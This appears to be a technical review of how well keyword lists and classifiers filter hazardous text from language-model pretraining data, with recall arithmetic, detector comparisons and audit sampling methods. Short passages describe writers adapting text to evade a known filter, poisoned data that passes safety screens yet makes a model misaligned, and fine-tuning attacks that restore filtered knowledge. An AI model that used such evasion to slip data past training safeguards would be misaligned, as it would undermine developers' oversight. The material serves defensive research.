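The published miss rates apply only to a filter that reads commit messages. One that also searched the changed code would presumably miss less, because it would find some listed terms in comments and function names. It would also raise more false alarms, since much ordinary code handles passwords, permissions and memory. The comparison requires a corpus that includes commits. A corpus with only the latest version of each file contains no commit messages and no record of the code before the repair. Most of what the model could learn about vulnerabilities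 would then come from advisories, tutorials and discussions, where writers usually name the subject.

No developer appears to have published a filter that removes cybersecurity text by keyword. Anthropic has described an experiment in removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it used a classifier. *kyle o brien s shortform*, an online thread started by O'Brien, who led EleutherAI's filtering work, includes a comment expressing interest in how well developers could remove knowledge of cyberattacks without harming ordinary programming skills. Separating the two is difficult because programmers need to understand many of the flaws that attackers exploit in order to avoid creating them.

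The published keyword lists for cybersecurity are meant to collect security text rather than remove it. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco gathered text to make a model better at security work. Its filter kept any web page containing at least one of about 800 terms. Kassianik and colleagues say that the filter had high recall but let in many irrelevant pages, so they trained a small classifier on 26,000 labelled documents to do better. Missed pages mattered little for that purpose. A developer who reused the list to keep security knowledge out of a model would need much stronger evidence of high recall.

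Cisco's experience also suggests that some security text disappears from ordinary training data by accident. Pages about security often contain code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, which can make them look non-English. Kassianik and colleagues found that the language filter behind FineWeb, a popular web corpus, would discard useful material such as CVE descriptions. In their own trials, standard quality filters removed some pages of the CVE database and of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Developers should not count on this as a safeguard, because the filters remove terse reference pages, while a fluent hacking tutorial would look like good English prose.

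### When authors avoid the listed words on purpose

The estimates so far all concern writers who aren't trying to avoid a filter. But people who write hazardous text might avoid certain words on purpose, as Firefox developers do in commit messages, and their reasons affect what a filter's developer can do about it.

Some people who use substitute words will be trying to get past a website's moderators and won't have thought about AI training, but their posts may still end up in a corpus. Other members of the group have to understand the substitutes, so the words should recur, and someone who reads enough posts can add them to a list. The list will go out of date as the group's vocabulary changes. There is little evidence of how common such substitution is in text about weapons or dangerous biology.

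Someone who wants to get a particular text into a model's training data is harder to stop, because they can adapt the text to what they know about the filter. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Their experiment tested harmful behaviour, not hazardous knowledge, but the same concern applies to any filter that the text's writer can test against or predict.

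The Poisson model does not apply when writers deliberately avoid listed terms, because the number of those terms in a document is then no longer a matter of chance. A recall figure from ordinary documents is no guide either, however carefully it was measured. A developer can estimate accidental misses by reading a random sample of what the filter let through, but deliberate ones may be too rare to appear in that sample, and the writers can change their wording afterwards.

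## Choosing between a word list, a classifier and both

A developer can combine a word list and a classifier in series or in parallel. In series, the classifier runs only on documents that the list flags, and the filter removes those that the classifier also flags. In parallel, the classifier runs on every document and the filter removes anything that either one flags, so only this arrangement can catch documents that the list missed.

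### How recall combines

Three numbers determine the recall of both arrangements:

- L is the list's recall.
- C is the classifier's recall on the target documents that the list flags.
- M is the classifier's recall on the target documents that the list misses.

series recall = L × C

parallel recall = L + (1 − L) × M

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 target documents. The list flags 800 of them, and the classifier recognises 90% of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. In series, the filter removes 720, a recall of 72%. In parallel, it removes 980, a recall of 98%. Even a perfect classifier couldn't raise recall in series above 80%.

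The parallel figure is optimistic because a list and a classifier often miss the same documents. The next table keeps the classifier's recall at 90% but places more of its 100 misses among the 200 documents that the list misses.

| Classifier's recall on documents the list misses (M) | Classifier's recall on documents the list flags (C) | Series recall | Parallel recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72% | 98% |
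| 70% | 95% | 76% | 94% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

In the last row the list contributes nothing to the parallel filter, because the classifier already finds everything the list finds.

A classifier's training data can create this overlap. EleutherAI trained its classifier on the same papers that supplied the blocklist's terms, and on web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The training data therefore included few, if any, target documents without listed terms, so the classifier might miss such documents. A test on flagged documents wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures C and not M.

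Running the list and the classifier in parallel also combines their false alarms. Suppose the same corpus holds 99,000 other documents, and the list flags 9% of them and the classifier 2%, independently.

| Arrangement | Targets removed | Other documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 800 | 8,910 | 8% |
| Classifier alone | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Series | 720 | 178 | 80% |
| Parallel | 980 | 10,712 | 8% |

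Adding this list to the classifier in parallel removes 80 more targets and 8,732 more harmless documents, or 109 harmless documents for each extra target, so a broad list is a poor choice for parallel use. A developer could remove documents outright only if they match the most precise terms, and send those that match other terms to the classifier. The 80% precision estimate for using the list and classifier in series is also too high, because both are likely to flag a harmless virology paper.

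### What it costs to classify everything

Developers usually put the word list first to save computing. In EleutherAI's two-stage filter, the classifier ran on only the 8% or 9% of documents that the word list flagged. The whole filter, including labelling data and training the classifier, used 0.83% as much computing as training the language model.

Classifying the flagged documents took about 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Based on the published counts, classifying every document would have taken about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, if flagged documents are of average length. Adding the one-off computation brings the total to about 3.5% of the training computation. The true figure may be lower, since flagged documents are probably longer than most.

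The difference between 0.83% and 3.5% of training compute may matter to a small research group. It should matter less to a developer of large models, because the compute needed to train on each token grows with the model's size, while the compute needed to classify it does not. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, classifying everything would take about 0.35% of training compute, so the saving is a weak reason to accept whatever the list misses.

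### Detectors that read the code change

In software, a detector that reads only the code change should complement a keyword search well, because it doesn't rely on the commit message, which may be uninformative. VulFixMiner, from 2021, is the usual baseline. It passes the added and removed lines of each file through CodeBERT, combines the results for the whole commit, and ranks commits by how likely they are to fix a vulnerability. CoLeFunDa also uses CodeBERT, but adds artificially varied examples of changed functions and contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar changes similarly.

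Later detectors represent the change as a graph. *VFFINDER* (Nguyen, Vu and Vo, 2023) builds trees of the code's grammatical structure before and after the commit, merges them, and marks each part as added, deleted or unchanged. It then trains a neural network on the merged graph. GRAPE also uses a graph, and it lost about half its recall when Irsan and colleagues tested it on supposedly unreported fixes.

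Fixseeker, the detector by Cheng and colleagues, uses the relationships between separate edits in one commit. The team found that over 70% of 11,900 known fixes changed more than one block of code. Fixseeker links two blocks if one calls the other, data passes between them, one controls whether the other runs, or both were edited in nearly the same way. In the wireless-driver fix, for example, it can connect the new range check to the caller's new error handling.

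Both teams tested VulFixMiner and another detector, Midas, on C and C++ code and got very different results. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Detector | Test on projects absent from training | Test with a plain 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| VulFixMiner | 47%, 42% | 80%, 77% |
| Midas | 53%, 25% | 78%, 90% |
| VFFINDER | 86%, 57% | 78%, 83% |
| Fixseeker | not tested | 82%, 90% |

Nguyen and colleagues ran the first test on 105 projects left out of the detectors' training data. They could not include CoLeFunDa because its code was unavailable. Cheng and colleagues ran the second test and say only that they split the dataset 80/20, so commits from the same project could have been on both sides. That may explain much of the gap, though the data also differed in other ways. Recall on a new project will probably be closer to the first column.

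VFFINDER's recall also depended on the size of the change, rising from 24% on the smallest changes to 93% on the largest. The median security fix in Li and Paxson's data changed only 7 lines, so many real fixes are of the size that VFFINDER is most likely to miss.

Fixseeker's F1 on C and C++ fell from 0.86 to 0.50 when the data contained 25 other commits for every fix. Cheng and colleagues don't give precision and recall separately for that test. An F1 of 0.50 could mean 90% recall with about 35% precision, or 50% for both, and the two cases would suit very different users. Cheng and colleagues do report that a reviewer who read the top-ranked 5% of changed lines would find 64% of the fixes.

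Their choice of harmless examples also affects the scores. They discarded ordinary commits whose messages contained security keywords, in case some were undocumented fixes. But by their definition a silent fix has no such keywords, so this step removes commits that a word search would catch and leaves silent fixes among the harmless examples. It may also remove ordinary changes to security code, which are the hardest to tell from fixes.

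Neither test measures M, the detector's recall on fixes that a keyword list misses. In both, the detector was given no commit messages, not even the explicit ones. Researchers could measure M by running a detector on the 1,159 known fixes whose messages matched no keywords in *Learning to Catch Security Patches*. Detectors and keyword lists probably do miss different fixes. In Irsan and colleagues' tests, CodeBERT found fewer than 5% of the JavaVFC fixes from code alone, although a keyword search had found all of them.

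Developers may still need a fast first stage. Fixseeker takes 12 to 31 seconds on average to build the graph for a commit. A single process taking 12 seconds per commit would need more than six months to get through the Linux kernel's 1.4 million commits.

### Language models and agents

*From LLMs to Agents* (2025) tested six language models in three set-ups. In the first, the model received only the code change. In the second, it also received the commit message and any CVE number or weakness category. In the third, it worked as an agent and could request more details of the change or its message before deciding.

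The paper reports precision and F1 but not recall, which follows from the other two:

recall = precision × F1 / (2 × precision − F1)

The table applies this formula to three of the language-model results and two older detectors. The recall figures are approximate because the published scores are slightly inconsistent with each other.

| Detector | Precision | F1 | Implied recall | False-positive rate |
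|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchFinder | 75% | 84% | 94% | 46% |
| RepoSPD | 83% | 68% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, code change only | 86% | 66% | 53% | 21% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 86% | 56% | 41% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as an agent | 87% | 46% | 31% | 10% |

The researchers emphasise the agents' low false-positive rates, but the agents also missed most of the fixes. If the GPT-4o agent checked only the commits flagged by a keyword list with 80% recall, and did as well on them as in this test, the two together would find only 33% of fixes. Running both on every commit and keeping any that either one flagged would find 88%.

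The high precision also depends on the share of security fixes in the test data, which appear to make up roughly two-thirds of the commits. If only 4% of commits were fixes, the DeepSeek agent's precision would be about 12%.

The extra information in the second set-up may have given away some answers, since a CVE number is a strong sign of a security fix. Even so, average F1 rose only from 52% to 56%. All six models are old (GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025), and newer ones could do far better. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have hurt models that reason at length.

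In *Favia*, Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) gave their agent much more information. For each published CVE, PatchFinder ranks the project's commits and passes the ten most likely fixes to the agent. The agent reads the description of the flaw, searches the code as it was before the commit, opens files, and decides within 20 steps whether the commit fixed that flaw. Its recall on the shortlisted commits was as high as 98%.

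The shortlists, however, contained only 48% of the known fixes. Overall recall was therefore at most 0.48 × 0.98, or 47%, and a better agent could add only one percentage point. PatchFinder's developers had reported that its top ten contained 81% of fixes, but on different data. A developer who relied on that figure would have greatly overestimated how many fixes this pipeline could find.

Storhaug and colleagues also compared the shortlists with random commits from the same projects. F1 was as much as 95% higher with random commits, because most of them look nothing like the fix. Similarly, a second-stage text classifier could look much better when tested on random web pages than on the near-misses that a blocklist sends it. Favia also can't look for unreported fixes, because it starts from a published CVE.

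### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried both arrangements on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Working at Anthropic, they built several kinds of detector:

- a small language model that they trained on labelled harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions describing the harmful content
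- a comparison of two models, which flags a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does
- FastText, a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of words
- a list of harmful named entities, which scores a document by how densely the names occur

Unlike EleutherAI's rule of two listed terms, the density score won't flag a long document just because a name appears twice, but it can be low for a long, mostly harmless document that contains a short hazardous passage.

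The team had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some. Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless set, and a version of Claude without refusal training answered WMDP benchmark questions to produce the harmful set. Claude with instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small trained model scored 0.94. The team left the name list out of this test because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

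Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team ran the small model on every document. They then compared three filters by training language models on the text each one left in: the small model alone, the small model with Claude checking what it flagged, and the small model with the name list flagging documents in parallel.

Claude's checks made the filter useless despite the F1 of 0.96. The resulting models did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions may not capture a subtle definition of harm. A second stage can only clear documents, so if Claude wrongly cleared many harmful ones, the filter would have let them through.

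The name list brought no consistent improvement. The researchers think the small model may already have caught most of the documents containing those names, which would be the overlap in the last row of the recall table. The list might also have caught extra documents whose content the benchmark didn't test. Counting the documents that only the list flagged, and having people read a sample of them, would help distinguish these explanations.

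The team chose the classifier alone. At their preferred threshold, filtering lowered the trained model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. There was no significant loss on general knowledge, science, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisier.

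The remaining 5.8 points don't show how many harmful documents got through, because a model might answer some questions using ordinary science and others by spotting patterns in the answer choices. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the intended content. This is evidence of precision, but it doesn't show how many harmful documents were missed.

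### EleutherAI's models, pipeline by pipeline

EleutherAI trained models with different filters in the main training stage and in the shorter stage that followed. The table gives their scores on the 868 robust multiple-choice questions and on 1,076 cloze questions. In the cloze questions, the choices are never shown together, and the one to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing would score 25% on both sets. The last column gives the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language.

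| Filter in main stage | Filter in later stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| List | List | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| List | List, then classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| List, then classifier | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Every filter took the cloze score to about chance. EleutherAI concludes that the list alone suppresses hazardous knowledge slightly better, while the classifier preserves more general ability. The first claim is hard to establish from these scores, because with this many questions each score has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the filtered models differ by less than that on both tests.

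The general scores are noisy too. Most of the apparent gain from adding the classifier comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The unfiltered model scores 47.08% on it in one table and 51.87% in another, a larger difference than any in the general average. Overall, the results suggest that all four filters worked about equally well on these questions and did no obvious damage to general ability.

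The classifier still nearly halved the share of documents removed in the later training stage, from 9.36% with the list alone to 4.96% with the two-stage filter. It probably lowered recall only slightly, because EleutherAI set a cautious threshold and removed a flagged document if the classifier scored any part of it above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who copied the design but used the common threshold of 0.5 would let through many more of the documents that the list had flagged.

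The low scores seem to reflect missing knowledge rather than confusion about the test format. When the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, each gained only about 2 points on the hazardous questions.

The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the biology papers far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The full attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create.

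Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. In a separate test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of the target papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when someone both trained the model further and supplied text. So even with a complete word list, a developer whose model can search the web can't rely on filtering alone.

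The benchmark and the word list both came from the WMDP papers, so the benchmark tests little of what the list missed on other subjects. Anthropic's study partly shares this weakness because it drew both its harmful test documents and its final evaluation from WMDP questions. Questions written by experts who had seen neither the papers nor the list would be a better check.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

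A hazardous passage may be a small part of a useful document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested whether developers could remove only that passage. The goal was to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of related biology. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge because the models were too small to test for dangerous abilities.

They first used a larger model's internal features, each associated with a describable concept, to label medical tokens in sample documents. They then trained a small classifier to label such tokens across the whole corpus. In one version, the new model could read the labelled tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

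A word list would probably match only "catheter" in "insert the catheter" and leave the instruction around it, while the classifier is meant to mark the whole phrase. The classifier also uses the text on both sides of a word, so it can distinguish a computer virus from a biological one.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens made medical text about as hard to predict as it would be for an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods became more effective as models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

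Token filtering could make a broad word list more useful. A false alarm would remove a few sentences instead of a whole paper, so the developer could keep less precise terms in the list. But if the token classifier reads only flagged documents, it can't remove hazardous text from documents the list misses.

The researchers also trained strong classifiers on labels from deliberately weak ones. The strong token classifier outperformed the weak classifier that labelled its training data, but the strong document classifier did worse than the one that labelled its data. If the same holds for labels from a word list, a developer who trains a document classifier on them may get one that only reproduces the list's decisions and runs more slowly. Nobody seems to have tested this with a word list.

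### What leftover text does to a model

How much the misses matter depends on how much a model can learn from the remaining text. The most useful evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The researchers took a classifier that mislabeled about 11% of tokens, flipped a chosen share of its labels at random, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

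When the labels were good, small increases in error made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were bad. The last few percentage points of recall may therefore matter more than the earlier ones, and developers can't assume that halving the hazardous text a filter misses will halve the harm.

The flips caused false alarms as well as misses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leftover text. But losing a random tenth of ordinary text should have little specific effect on medical ability, so most of the damage probably came from the medical tokens that got through. The researchers could partly compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold and removing much more text, but this reduced other abilities too.

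Models can learn some abilities from small scraps of text. According to the same paper, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A language may be easier to learn this way than a laboratory procedure, because each phrase illustrates general patterns, whereas a procedure may depend on a detail that appears in only one place.

EleutherAI trained its filtered models further on 305 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology, and the models largely resisted this attack. If one in 1,000 of the documents that its blocklist let through were a target, a model would have trained on about 460 million tokens of target text. That is more than the attack used, but the models' resistance suggests that a leak of that size might not fully restore the knowledge. The comparison is loose, because web pages are less technical than the papers,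 and the attack presented its text all at once instead of spreading it through 500 billion other tokens.

Missed examples could matter more in larger models. The token-filtering study found that filtering worked better as models grew, but its largest model was tiny by current standards. According to the study, a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The study also mentions gradient routing, a training method that tries to confine a capability to one part of the network. In principle, unlabelled examples would then mostly affect that part too, and the developer could remove that part after training.

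Existing models may allow a more direct test. EleutherAI released a model whose training data was filtered with a classifier threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105, but did not evaluate it in its paper. That filter removed 2.02% of documents in the later training stage, compared with 4.96% for the more cautious threshold. Asking both models the same questions would show what the 0.5 model learned from the additional text. It wouldn't show the effect of documents that the blocklist missed, since both models trained on those.

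### What filters remove by mistake

A second stage doesn't guarantee that harmless documents survive. EleutherAI printed random examples of what its two-stage filter removed, and they include:

- a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer
- a translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring
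- an article on why doctors combine antibiotics

EleutherAI judged that most of the documents removed from Stack Exchange were probably false alarms, even though both the word list and the classifier had flagged all of them. The cautious threshold that protects recall also allows such errors.

General benchmarks may not reveal this damage, because a model could get much worse at answering questions about hepatitis treatment while its average score hardly changes. Anthropic's researchers found that overly aggressive filtering reduced performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology, so a developer should test those subjects separately.

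The errors may also affect some groups of people more than others. EleutherAI lists cultural bias among the known problems of filtering and cites, among other works, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). A list of offensive words can remove a group's own conversations if its members use a listed word for themselves or often discuss the abuse they receive.

An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 30% of the harmless documents written by members of one community, who write 0.5% of the corpus, and 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be only 2.14%, so a developer would need to measure that community's rate separately to notice the loss.

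Lists of hazardous science terms could affect other groups, though direct evidence is lacking. EleutherAI's 100 published terms include elvitegravir, an HIV drug, and microcephaly, a birth defect associated with the Zika virus. A page of advice for people with HIV, or for families in a region with Zika, could easily contain two listed terms. A list-only filter would remove such a page, though the classifier might have cleared it.

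*Position* cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies compile keywords to remove politically sensitive material from training data. The paper adds that the effects can spread to other countries' models, which learn from Chinese text that censors have already shaped. Outsiders can see which terms a published word list contains, but a classifier's weights reveal little about what it will remove. Even with a public list, outsiders may be unable to check the results. To guard against misuse, EleutherAI withheld the documents that its filters removed.

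## Auditing the documents a filter lets through

To find out how much hazardous text a filter misses, someone has to read some of the documents it lets through. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two corpora that are identical except that in one, every unflagged document is a target the filter missed. An auditor who reads only flagged documents sees the same thing in both, so no calculation from those documents can rule out the worse case.

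### The audit, step by step

1. Write down what counts as a target, with rulings on borderline cases. Recall depends on this definition, so two recall figures are comparable only if they share it.
2. Freeze the list, and record how many documents it flags and how many it lets through.
3. Draw a random sample of the unflagged documents.
4. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing each other's answers. They should also not know which documents the list flagged, so it helps to mix in some flagged ones.
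5. Divide the number of targets found by the sample size to estimate the elusion rate, and calculate a confidence interval for it.
6. Convert the elusion rate to recall.

If T is the number of targets among the flagged documents, U is the number of unflagged documents and E is the elusion rate, then:

recall = T / (T + E × U)

The upper end of the interval for E gives the lower end of the interval for recall.

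The list has to stay frozen because if a builder reads the misses and adds terms to catch them, the new list will do well on that sample whether or not it does well elsewhere. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even learning whether a list passed can influence the next version. The simplest remedy is to test each revised list on a fresh sample.

Li, Sha and Chen (2026) ran a similar audit on a different kind of filter in *TensorBound*. Language models screened 7,509 public records for reports of a certain type of bug in the software that runs AI models on hardware, and excluded 6,729. The researchers froze their rules, drew 600 of the excluded records at random, and had two people label them without seeing the models' decisions. The two agreed on 592 before any discussion, and the final labels showed that the models had wrongly excluded four of the 600.

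Four of the 600 sampled exclusions were misses, so 99.33% were correct. That rate implies about 45 misses among all the excluded records, and the study confirmed only 264 reports among the records it kept. Estimated recall is therefore about 85%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%.

Li and colleagues had also required the audit to show that at least 95% of exclusions were correct. It would have passed with up to 21 misses in the sample, which would have put estimated recall at about 53%. Anyone who sets a pass mark for a filter should therefore state it as a recall figure.

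### How many documents an auditor would have to read

In the main training stage, EleutherAI's blocklist flagged about 34.5 million documents and let through about 375.4 million. The calculations here assume that 11.4% of the flagged documents (about 3.9 million) are targets, based on the earlier estimate from Llama's labels. Nobody has checked that share against the whole corpus.

To reach 98% recall, the list can miss at most about 80,000 targets, or about one in 4,700 unflagged documents (0.021%).

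If the true elusion rate is E, a random sample of n documents contains no targets with probability (1 − E)<sup>n</sup>. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/E. An auditor who reads n documents and finds no targets can therefore be 95% confident that the elusion rate is below about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is almost the same for large samples.

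| Recall to be shown | Most targets the list can miss | Highest elusion rate | Documents to read, if none is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 437,000 | 0.116% | about 2,600 |
| 98% | about 80,000 | 0.021% | about 14,000 |
| 99% | about 40,000 | 0.011% | about 28,000 |

The number of documents to read depends on the elusion rate, not on the size of the corpus. A company with a corpus 50 times as large could use the same sample sizes if the list flagged the same share of documents and the same share of those were targets.

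An auditor can't avoid this work by choosing documents cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit that can rule out m misses without assuming where the targets are must read a number of unflagged documents roughly proportional to U/m. This holds even if the auditor also reads every flagged document and chooses each new document based on the earlier ones.

A test that allows no targets in the sample is hard to pass. A list with a true recall of 99% would leave an average of about 1.5 targets in a sample of 14,000 documents, so it would fail to show 98% recall more than three times in four. A list would need a true recall of about 99.8% to pass three times in four. A good list is more likely to pass if the auditor takes a larger sample and allows some misses. With about 79,000 documents and up to 10 targets allowed, the auditor could still conclude that recall is at least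 98%, and a list with 99% recall would pass about 77% of the time.

An auditor can still learn from a failed test. The next table shows what they could conclude from 14,000 documents, again assuming that the list caught 3.9 million targets.

| Targets found in the sample | Estimated recall | Lower limit of recall, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 95.9% |
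| 5 | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 93.6% | 89.6% |

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that a small sample with no relevant documents can give a false impression of perfect recall, as the top row illustrates. A sample of 100 documents would most likely contain no targets either, so its recall estimate would also be 100%, but with a lower limit of only about 26%.

All these figures depend on the 11.4%. If only 5% of the flagged documents are targets, finding no targets in 14,000 documents shows a recall of about 95.6%, and showing 98% would take about 32,000 documents. If 20% are targets, about 8,000 would be enough to show 98%.

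The auditor should therefore also sample the flagged documents, and have the same people label both samples by the same definition. Each sample adds some uncertainty, so the unflagged sample has to be larger. If the auditor splits the 5% allowance for error equally between the two samples, labels 75,000 flagged documents and gets the same result as Llama, the unflagged sample has to grow from 14,000 to about 17,600 documents.

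The cost is moderate. Reading 14,000 documents at two minutes each would take one person about 470 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $23,000, or twice as much with two readers. By comparison, EleutherAI's computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs was worth $476,000.

Overall recall can be high even when the filter misses every target in one type of document. If forum posts contain 1% of the targets and the list misses all of them, recall could still be 99%. A developer who is worried about forum posts, or about text in another language, needs a separate sample of those documents.

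### When the labeller makes mistakes

Suppose the person or model labelling the sample mistakes one harmless document in 1,000 for a target. That error rate is very low by ordinary standards, but it would produce about 14 false alarms in a sample of 14,000 documents. If the sample contained no real targets, the auditor would estimate an elusion rate of 0.1% and a recall of about 91%, when correct labels would have supported a recall of at least 98%.

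Experts therefore need to review every document that the labeller marks as a target. This would take them little time, since there would be only a dozen or two. A sensible approach is to have a language model or trained reader go through the whole sample, and have experts make the final decision on the documents marked as targets.

Expert review of the positives can't recover targets that the labeller overlooked. To measure those misses, the auditor can plant known targets in the sample and see how many the labeller finds. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used planted defects in this way to test AI reviewers of software designs, along with sham defects to measure false alarms. It then corrected the results with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

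corrected rate = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the share the reviewer flags, s is the share of real cases the reviewer catches, and f is the false-alarm rate.

This correction works badly when targets are rarer than false alarms. Suppose a labeller marks 17 of 14,000 documents as targets and catches 90% of real ones. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the corrected elusion rate is about 0.024% and recall is about 97.8%. Recall would be about 95.8% with a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, and about 99.8% with a rate of 0.12%. An auditor could hardly tell these false-alarm rates apart, because even with 10 false alarms on 10,000 harmless test documents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Expert review is much more reliable because it removes the false alarms instead of estimating them.

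Targets that the labeller misses affect the result less. If it catches only half of the real targets, and experts find none among the documents it flags, the highest possible elusion rate doubles. But the guaranteed recall falls only from 98% to about 96%.

The planted targets have to resemble the documents a keyword list would miss, because most labellers could spot a virology paper full of listed terms. A better test would use targets that experts have rewritten without those terms, or documents that earlier audits found the list had missed. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* similarly notes that its correction assumes reviewers make errors at the same rate on planted defects as on real ones.

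### What lawyers learned from auditing keyword searches

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which lawyers often find with keyword searches. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well this worked on just under 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

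Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%. The best single search found 78.7% of the relevant documents.

True recall was probably even lower, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the unretrieved set that they expected to be rich in relevant documents and did not count misses elsewhere. A random sample of the whole set would have had to be enormous, since for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. The lawyers who labelled the samples did not know that the documents came from outside their own search results.

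Many of the missed documents used different words for the subject. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The evaluators followed one device through the files under five names: "trap correction", "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They spent over 40 hours on this and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, they added 26 words and phrases to the original three.

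The 20% figure doesn't apply to training-data filters. The paralegals needed result sets small enough to read, so they often required four or five terms to appear together, while EleutherAI's blocklist flags any document with two of its 6,178 terms. The lawyers' overconfidence is more relevant. They knew the case well and saw that most of the documents they received were useful, but they couldn't learn anything from this about the documents they never saw.

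Courts have since asked for evidence about the documents a search leaves behind, which lawyers call the null set. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, a federal court in the 2018 case *City of Rockford* required a random sample of the null set, known as an elusion test, even though both sides had agreed to a keyword search. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that elusion tests are appealing because, when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to give useful estimates.

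A 2023 patent case shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over documents, describes it in his *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. The company Deal Genius redid four of its email searches and handed over 54 documents. It then read a random sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

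That rate implies about 490 missed documents, nine times as many as the company had just handed over. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated about 530 missed documents in it. Recall for the new searches would be about 10%, but this estimate relies on only two documents, so the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 47%. Deal Genius also handed over documents at other times, so this isn't the recall for the whole case.

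The other side then proposed a new search that kept two terms from an earlier search but replaced words beginning with "infring" with two people's surnames. It matched 28 documents in the null set, all of them relevant. The elusion test's sample had contained none of them. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, so this doesn't suggest that the sample was faulty, though Favro thought it might mean the test was unreliable. A random sample can estimate how many documents a search missed, but it will rarely find the ones that a better search term would.

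Favro gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate that two sides might agree on, and warns that it may be too lenient when relevant documents are rare. In EleutherAI's corpus, an elusion rate of 2% would mean 7.5 million missed targets and a recall of about 34%.

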